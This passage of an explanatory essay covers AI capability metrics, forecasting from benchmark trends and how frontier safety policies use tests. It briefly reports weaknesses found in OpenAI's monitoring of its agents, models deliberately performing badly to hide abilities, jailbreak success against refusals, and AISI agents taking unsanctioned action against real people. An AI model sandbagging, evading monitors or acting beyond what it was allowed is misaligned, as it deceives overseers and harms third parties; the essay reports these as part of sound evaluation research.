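The average, 0.831, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e^0.831, or about 2.3, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The fourth token contributes more than two-thirds of the total because the logarithm heavily penalises giving a low probability to the token that actually appears.

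Prediction is closely related to compression. In information theory, a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a better predictor can be used to store the same text in fewer bits. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, 1,000 tokens take about 1,310 bits, and at 0.76 they take about 1,100. For this reason, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor.

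### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by Pachocki with a chart of the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column below assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning.

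| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

These small differences multiply over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 instead of 0.91 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3.3 million (e^15) times as high. To do this consistently, it has to use more of what determines the next token, such as the purpose of a function defined many lines earlier.

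Pachocki's case for perplexity as a measure starts from his view that pretraining creates most of a model's latent abilities, and that later steps such as reinforcement learning and prompting mainly draw them out. For example, GPT-4 could already reason productively in steps, which led OpenAI to train the later reasoning models. If he is right, perplexity tracks the source of new abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test.

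He also argues that the measure will remain useful. Most modern benchmarks would have been pointless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 largely saturated those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, similar to its recent run of results in mathematics. He wants developers to agree on common limits defined partly by perplexity.

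### The limits of perplexity

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture improvements made outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

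It is hard to tell how much progress a given drop in log-perplexity represents because the lowest possible value is unknown. On OpenAI's code, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller drops to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so a flattening curve would not by itself mean that progress had slowed.

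thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own chart hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over part of that period, from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold. Pachocki could answer that the later models drew out abilities already latent in GPT-4. Even so, someone who followed only perplexity from 2023 to 2025 would have missed most of the increase in what people could do with the models.

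Part of that flat stretch may also come from a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 76 for each of two models. If one model's tokenizer, the program that divides the text, splits the passage into 100 tokens, that model's log-perplexity is 0.76. If the other model's tokenizer splits it into 80 longer tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.95, although both models predicted the passage equally well. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected chart would make the later models look worse than they were.

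Dividing the total number of bits by the file's size in bytes, instead of by the number of tokens, would remove this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might need to report this figure, called bits per byte. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base needed no conversion because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. These two companies' scores can be compared, but including other companies would require either access to OpenAI's private code or a new test text that no developer has trained on.

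The link between particular scores and particular abilities is weaker than it looks in the table. Pachocki himself writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The jump in mathematics happened once, in one company's models, and training methods were improving along with perplexity. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model at 0.70 to be more capable than one at 0.76, but not to predict any specific new ability from the score.

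Despite these problems, the chart goes beyond public catalogues by including an internal model more advanced than GPT-6.2 and showing that the company's pretraining improved quickly in 2026 after years of little change. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and computing investments, and to a lesser extent to automation. This differs from METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but the two explanations are compatible because they concern different companies and perplexity covers only pretraining.

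### Calls for Anthropic to publish its scores

Several people then called on Anthropic to publish its own scores. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, had no inside knowledge but suspected that equivalent numbers were already in the redacted part of METR's report. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi thought securities rules might make it risky to publish such numbers soon. Anthropic had also said it preferred tests of capability, though thezvi complained that it had not named a specific alternative.

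Capability tests have advantages over perplexity for setting a limit. Perplexity counts only pretraining, so a company that has reached an agreed limit can keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without changing its score. A company could also game the limit by leaving text that resembles the test out of its training data, so that a capable model scores badly on that kind of text. Both problems are worse for a limit than for a public record, because a developer has little reason to make its model look weak when the score has no consequences.

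How far perplexity could replace capability tests depends on what later training adds to a model. If later training only brings out abilities gained in pretraining, perplexity is a good early warning, even if those abilities take another year to appear. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. The period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 fits both possibilities, so a catalogue would do best to record perplexity beside benchmark scores for the same model. Perplexity scores from one company over time are already useful for this, though scores from different companies are not comparable.

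### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic is also bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, as part of its commitment to "pacing the frontier". In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR's study of acceleration is separate from this arrangement and began well before it. But he cites the study as an example of why embedded evaluators are useful, since reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

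The public benefits from evaluations of an unreleased model only when evaluators are free to publish their findings, and it benefits more when they can publish early. The findings lose much of their value once the model is public and anyone can test it.

An evaluator with this access can check things that outside tests can't reveal, such as whether a developer already has a much stronger model than the one it sells, or whether a published score came from the version it sells. Evaluators can also examine things other than capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents, and found several. OpenAI replied that it had fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

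Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the study, when METR had not yet reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR was there by invitation and, unlike bank examiners, had no legal power to demand such information.

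Embedded evaluators could help public catalogues most by publishing a few standard facts about each company's strongest internal model: when its training finished, how far it leads the best released model on a named index, and who ran the tests. These facts would not reveal how the company trained the model. Even a redacted entry would be useful if the evaluator could say, as METR did, that important evidence was missing.

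## How well do these records support forecasts?

Public capability records have supported good predictions of the next score on a broad index. They are less reliable for predicting when AI will gain a particular ability, and least reliable for predicting AI's effects outside tests.

### From past scores to a date

To get a date from a record, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a trend to past results and extends the trend until it crosses a threshold. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ECI is Epoch AI's composite index of many benchmarks, and each of the 13 models had the highest ECI when it came out. The line rises 14 points a year. Epoch AI extended it to 1 January 2027 and added a range that should contain the next leading model's score with 90% probability.

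Suppose the threshold is an ECI of 170. The line reaches it in the first days of January 2027. The top of the range reaches it in mid-August 2026, and the bottom would reach it in about mid-April 2027 if it kept rising at the same rate, which gives a window of about eight months. That window accounts only for uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of models around the line, not for a change in the trend.

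The line's first forecast was accurate. It predicted that the next leading model would score 165 to 166 in September, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. However, the forecast extended only three months past the last model used to fit the line. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results arrive, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161 to 162 between the two analyses.

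Ho and colleagues had made a longer forecast in late 2025, in the paper behind the index. On their scale, the ability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending this trend to October 2028 gave them a score of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 units is about 13 ECI points. At that rate, the top score would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 164 in September 2026, two points below GPT-6 Astra's score.

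A score of 4.4 means little by itself, so the researchers converted it into a METR time horizon with a formula fitted to past models:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is the model's score. The reported time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting a score of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks is only a rough indication of scale, because adding 0.1 to the score lengthens the result by 45% and the models the formula is based on had time horizons of a few hours at most.

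### The speed-up of 2024

A single straight line can hide a change of speed. When Ho and colleagues allowed their line to bend once, its slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The later rate is above the interval they gave for their forecast, presumably because the forecast averaged slow and fast periods. Three years at 0.69 instead of 0.55 would add 0.42 units, which makes the time horizon almost five times as long under the conversion formula.

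Epoch AI found a similar bend in the ECI, using 17 leading models from December 2021 to December 2025. Its best estimate was that progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15 on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. It did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so the evidence is stronger for a speed-up than for a sudden one. Epoch AI later separated the models by type instead and found gains of 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning and 14 for reasoning models.

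The bend would have made a long forecast inaccurate. Someone who started from GPT-4 Turbo's score of about 128 in April 2024 and added 8 points a year would have predicted about 147 for September 2026, which is 19 points too low. Shorter forecasts were less affected. Ho and colleagues tested what their method would have predicted in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, and found that its forecast for the following year would have been only slightly too low.

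Ho and colleagues also tested how soon an analyst could detect an acceleration. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This false-alarm rate is a reason for caution about any newly announced acceleration, including METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic, which also comes from comparing two slopes.

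### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cyber tasks at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The two estimates lead to different dates. AISI measured 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings. A forecaster starting from that model would have expected eight-hour tasks in about January 2029 with the slower trend, or September 2027 with the faster one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

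Six tasks are too few for a precise measurement, and AISI timed people on these long tasks only a few times. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

The February estimate had looked stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Such a check can show that a past trend doesn't depend on one result, but the trend may still change. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and leaves open whether the two newer models belong to a faster trend.

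### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ten months before the end of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), revised a forecast for that date. The original forecast, made on 14 January, was for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Its median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra's median was higher because recent progress might have been faster.

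In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. Because the estimate was so uncertain, Cotra relied more on the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

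METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 hours, or a working week, which is well above Cotra's January median but well below the February guess. Neither forecast has a final result, because METR had changed its tasks by then and newer models may do better. If 40 hours is about right, the January median was too low by only 0.7 of a doubling, or three to five months of progress at recent rates.

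Cotra also forecast in January that the highest ECI would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September and Epoch AI's trend value of 169.9 for 31 December suggest that this forecast was close, although Cotra quickly abandoned the time-horizon forecast based on records from the same month. A small error in the growth rate changes a forecast of a linear index such as ECI by only a few points, but it multiplies a time-horizon forecast.

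### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 48 research-level problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* give the scores in between.

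| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | About 75% (version 2) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (version 2) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (version 2) |

A forecaster's prediction in January would have depended on the assumed shape of the trend. The score had risen by 26 percentage points in six months. A straight line through the scores at the start and end of that period reaches 66% in September. An S-shaped curve through the same scores, in which the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each month, reaches 89%. The S-curve is the better choice for a score that can't pass 100%, but its prediction was still too low. Epoch AI revised the test between January and the later scores,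 which may explain some of the jump from 31% to 75%.

People who bet on the outcome did no better. In spring 2026, bettors on the prediction site Manifold forecast the highest score that would be reached by the end of the year (Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). They considered 60–70% the most likely range and gave only a 4% chance to 90% or more.

There is only weak evidence that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage on FrontierMath, even though OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%.

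A forecast based on the general index would have underestimated the speed of these gains. Cotra had calculated that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers, but Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on them in June with an ECI of only 162. Models were improving faster in mathematics than in general. Epoch AI's mathematics index shows the same pattern, with GPT-6 Astra at 170 compared with 166 on the general index.

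Saturation also ends the series of scores. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presented a much harder mathematics test, the 68 unsolved Erdős problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A forecaster can't continue a trend from 97.6% on one test to 3% on another without knowing how the two tests are related, and scores so close to 0% and 100% provide little information about that.

### Costa's audit of the public record

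Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections. It includes evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Many forecasters use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, in place of the calendar. Their reasoning is that more compute produces more capable models, so planned spending on chips can help predict future ability. To fit such a trend, they need both a compute estimate and an ability measurement for the same models. Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of the 62:

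| Public data available | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute estimate only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **35** |

The gaps in the compute data are systematic. Developers of closed models often keep their compute secret, and none of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has an estimate. A trend fitted to the seven models with estimates would describe older models whose developers disclosed more or whose compute outsiders could estimate. The missing estimates are a serious problem for forecasts based on compute, but they don't affect a trend fitted to release dates, which are nearly always public.

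Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative events and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the 16 sources in the record are equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented ones. The 52 events also match two figures for each of 26 models, one at 50% success and one at 80%, so they provide less independent evidence than 52 separate results would. If METR's tasks are unusual in some way, the resulting error affects all 52 events.

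The audit's third finding is that changing a test can change the measured rate of progress. Seven models had results on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their new time horizons against the logarithms of their old ones. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of six months on version 1.0 becomes about five months on version 1.1, although the models are the same. A forecaster who combined old results for early models with new results for later ones could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

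The slope is uncertain because it is based on only seven models. A sample this small would reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The slope also depends on the choice of scale. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, it was 0.98 when Costa used log-odds and 1.31 with percentages.

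Costa selected the 62 systems for the attempted forecast and for their importance, so the percentages describe this sample and not all frontier models. The absence of open-weight models with time horizons also depends on Costa's use of version 1.1 of METR's measurements. The table behind Epoch AI's study of the 2024 speed-up has older METR time horizons and compute estimates for nine open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI. The number of models with both a time horizon and a compute estimate is therefore small, but greater than seven.

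Costa proposes conditions for forecasting rather than ruling it out. Forecasters would state exactly what they are predicting, which version of a test they use and how it connects to earlier versions, and how they set up the models. They would also describe missing data, say how far their sources depend on each other, and test their method on past data under rules fixed in advance. Epoch AI's September forecast meets several of these conditions, since it states its target, the date of its data and its method. But the ECI combines scores that different organisations obtained with different setups, and Epoch AI's range includes no separate allowance for those differences.

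### Predicting the next score

The best evidence on short-range forecasts comes from a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened in late 2024. It asked people to predict various figures for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
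|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

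The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and those for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were within 13 percentage points. People who answered later had a much better starting point, because shortly after the survey opened OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations that some participants gave and found that many had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Even a rough trend would probably have been more useful here than an impression of difficulty.

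A record is therefore a good basis for predicting a score up to about a year ahead, provided that the test stays the same and has room for improvement. A broad index is safer than a single benchmark because an unusually fast gain in one field has less effect on it. Forecasts can still be wrong by 20 or 30 percentage points when scores on a test are rising steeply, as the Tier 4 results show.

### Dating a particular ability

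Forecasters can look at the same trend and predict dates years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predictions), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest time horizon at this success rate was 1.5 hours, or 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons at this success rate have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, models would reach eight hours in early 2027, so all three groups seem to have expected a slowdown or distrusted the trend.

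Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions and that people should look elsewhere for better information. He notes that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly from people in its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which may have encouraged slow work despite bonuses for speed. The graph's confidence intervals also treat the human completion times as exact.

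A common reply is that errors in the human times would change the level of the graph but not its slope. If every task's human time were overstated fivefold, all time horizons would fall by 2.3 doublings, and at 4.2 months per doubling models would reach a given threshold about ten months later. Witkin answers that the error may be worse for long tasks, where specialists would save the most time. Suppose the one-minute times are right and the eight-hour times are overstated fivefold. The growth measured as 8.9 doublings would then be 6.6, and a doubling time of seven months would become nine and a half. This would delay a distant threshold by years, but time horizons would still be growing exponentially.

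One reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some information, so people should decide how far to trust it and write down predictions that could test it. I find this position more convincing. AISI used different tasks and different experts and found a doubling time of 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 from METR's data, which would be a strange coincidence if METR's results were mostly noise. Forecasters who reject the trend would still have to base their decisions on something, such as the impressions that failed for Cybench. Witkin's criticisms are a good reason to use a wide range of dates.

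A bigger problem is that few abilities people care about correspond to a point on a graph. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) revises an earlier estimate that time horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The new estimate is about 20 times, with more than 100 considered plausible. A model with a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would have a 48-hour horizon on easily checked ones by the old estimate and a 240-hour horizon by the new one. Even a perfect forecast of time horizons on METR's tasks would therefore leave a wide range of possible dates for an ability such as "can rewrite a large program".

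The wording of forecasts adds further uncertainty. In January, Cotra listed five things that AI probably still would not be able to do by the end of 2026, including writing from scratch a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. According to thezvi, an OpenAI model had solved ten major open problems by August. People had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, so a strict judge could still say that the model had not written a paper from scratch. Whether or not the forecast counts as correct, it would have led readers to expect AI to be much worse at mathematics than it was.

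When a forecaster defines an ability as a score on an existing test, these records can support an estimated range of dates for when a model will reach that score. For an ability described in ordinary words, the forecaster also has to judge which score would be enough, and past scores alone can't determine that.

### Predicting effects outside tests

In the 2025 survey, forecasts about the wider world were less accurate than those about benchmarks. The median forecast for AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure, and the forecast for public concern was about three times too high. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given $19 billion, which is still too low.

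Participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. Their underestimates of both revenue and this risk are more surprising because half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

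Forecasters can make these errors even when they predict test scores accurately, because AI's effects also depend on prices, customers, rules and how companies organise their work. To predict those effects, forecasters need records of them, and these don't go back far. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new survey that asks about revenue, public opinion and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up people's work.

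Forecasters have little data to extrapolate from on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) starts from an estimate that AI doubles coding speed. The evidence for this estimate includes METR's trial, which found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees, whose answers averaged four times. The two groups used different tools at different times, and the employees were only guessing. The forecast assumes that the extra speed (the part above 1) doubles every five months. The extra speed is 0.2 at the top of METR's range and 3 in the Anthropic survey, a 15-fold difference. At that growth rate, starting from one number instead of the other shifts the date of any later milestone by about 20 months.

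## How are capability records used in safety decisions?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide which safeguards the model needs, and test results are much of the evidence for that decision. Several leading developers have published rules for making it, called frontier safety policies.

### From test results to safeguards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, eleven describe measures to stop outsiders from stealing model weights, and eight give conditions for halting development.

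A typical policy starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from a model's abilities to severe harm. The company works out what a model would have to contribute for someone to complete that path and sets that as the threshold. It then tests how close new models come to the threshold. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research.

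OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds in each area:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Opens a new route with no precedent |
| Example from biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for people with basic training to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
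| When safeguards must be ready | Before release, with security controls during development | During development, even if the company never plans a release |

The wording of a threshold can decide whether a model crosses it. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already offers the same help, a new one might fall short of Meta's threshold and still reach OpenAI's. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas Microsoft describes its thresholds in words. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily, but it stops being useful when the benchmark saturates.

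Companies revise these policies, so METR's comparison is a better guide to the method than to any company's current wording. Parts of the method now also appear in law and official guidance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a developer has to show that there is something its model can't do.

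OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for cyber security before it released GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it began testing its safeguards more heavily without waiting for proof.

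OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for those it considers risky, so neither the 8.5% nor the ten-attempt figure is an estimate of how often misuse succeeds.

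### The argument from failed tests

When a developer decides that a model does not need stronger safeguards, it often relies on an argument like this one:

1. The model fails test T.
2. Anything able to cause harm H would pass T.
3. The test drew out the model's best performance.
4. Therefore the model cannot cause H.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It can include an "inability" argument, which claims that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. AISI published a template for inability arguments about cyber attacks in November 2024. If such an argument is valid but its conclusion is false, at least one of its premises must be false.

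In practice the premises are only probable. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model can cause H, and that a model without the ability would certainly fail T. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers their estimate to 2.4%. If a clumsy scaffold would make a model with the ability fail half the time, a failure lowers their estimate only to 11%.

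### Tests that models no longer fail

Developers can use a test to argue that a model lacks a capability only if the model fails it, and frontier models now pass many of the tests that developers relied on. Anthropic had used test results to show that its earlier models were below its next threshold for AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high for that, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. The researchers knew the work and the model well, but they worked for the company selling it, so outsiders have good reason to want more evidence than the opinions of these 16 people.

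Harder tests take a lot of specialist time. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and new models may solve the tasks before the evaluators finish. Studies of how much a model helps people with real work can take months, by which time the developer may have released a successor. Evaluators embedded at developers could examine more evidence, but readers would have to trust their summaries.

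A model might pass every available test because the tests are easier than causing the harm they stand for. Harder tests would then restore the argument that the model can't cause that harm. The model might also pass because it can cause the harm. In that case, no accurate test would be reassuring, and the developer would have to base its safety argument on safeguards instead. In May 2025, AISI published an example of such a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

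### Harm without passing the test

A model can also contribute to harm even if it can't pass a capability test. Many tests measure what a model can do alone, but a person stuck on one step may need help only with that step. A model that completes nine of an attack's ten stages fails a test of the whole attack, yet it could be very useful to someone who can do the tenth.

Evaluators can also misjudge which tasks are hard for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

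| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". The labels are therefore an unreliable guide to how difficult the challenges are for models. GPT-6 Astra failed the Elite challenges but went on to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, so its failure on those challenges was not evidence that it couldn't do that.

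### Testing specially trained versions

Even a well-chosen test gives a false sense of security if evaluators don't get the model's best performance. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. The xAI and Magic policies set capability thresholds but don't include this intention.

Token limits are one common reason evaluators underestimate what models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network used 73.1 million tokens. Under AISI's 2.5-million-token limit for shorter cyber tasks, a typical run would have ended after using about 3% of the tokens it needed, and AISI would probably have recorded a failure.

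*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, argues that companies should go beyond bigger budgets and better prompts by training versions of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, and testing those. Without such versions, he writes, companies underestimate the risks. When he reviewed companies' public reports in 2025, only OpenAI had committed to this approach, and he found limited evidence that it was following through. He also proposes intermediate steps for companies that are unwilling or unable to adopt the approach in full.

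One commenter on Adler's post objected that nobody can test a model's most capable version at release, because people keep building better scaffolds and fine-tuned versions for months afterwards. Someone replied that this was true, but that companies sometimes already have a specialised version and don't seem to test it either. Another commenter, whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled thinking that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them.

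Adler's case is strongest for open-weight models, since outsiders can do the same special training. A specially trained version of a closed model may be more dangerous than anything the public can use, but this is acceptable when the aim is to set an upper limit, because overestimating the model is safer than underestimating it. Special training can also reveal abilities that stay hidden when a model refuses a task or deliberately does badly.

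The main drawback of testing at full strength is that the developer creates a dangerous model that someone could steal. The testing itself is also risky. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These risks are reasons to test in a very secure environment, and perhaps only for the few most serious threats.

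### AISI's hardest simulated network

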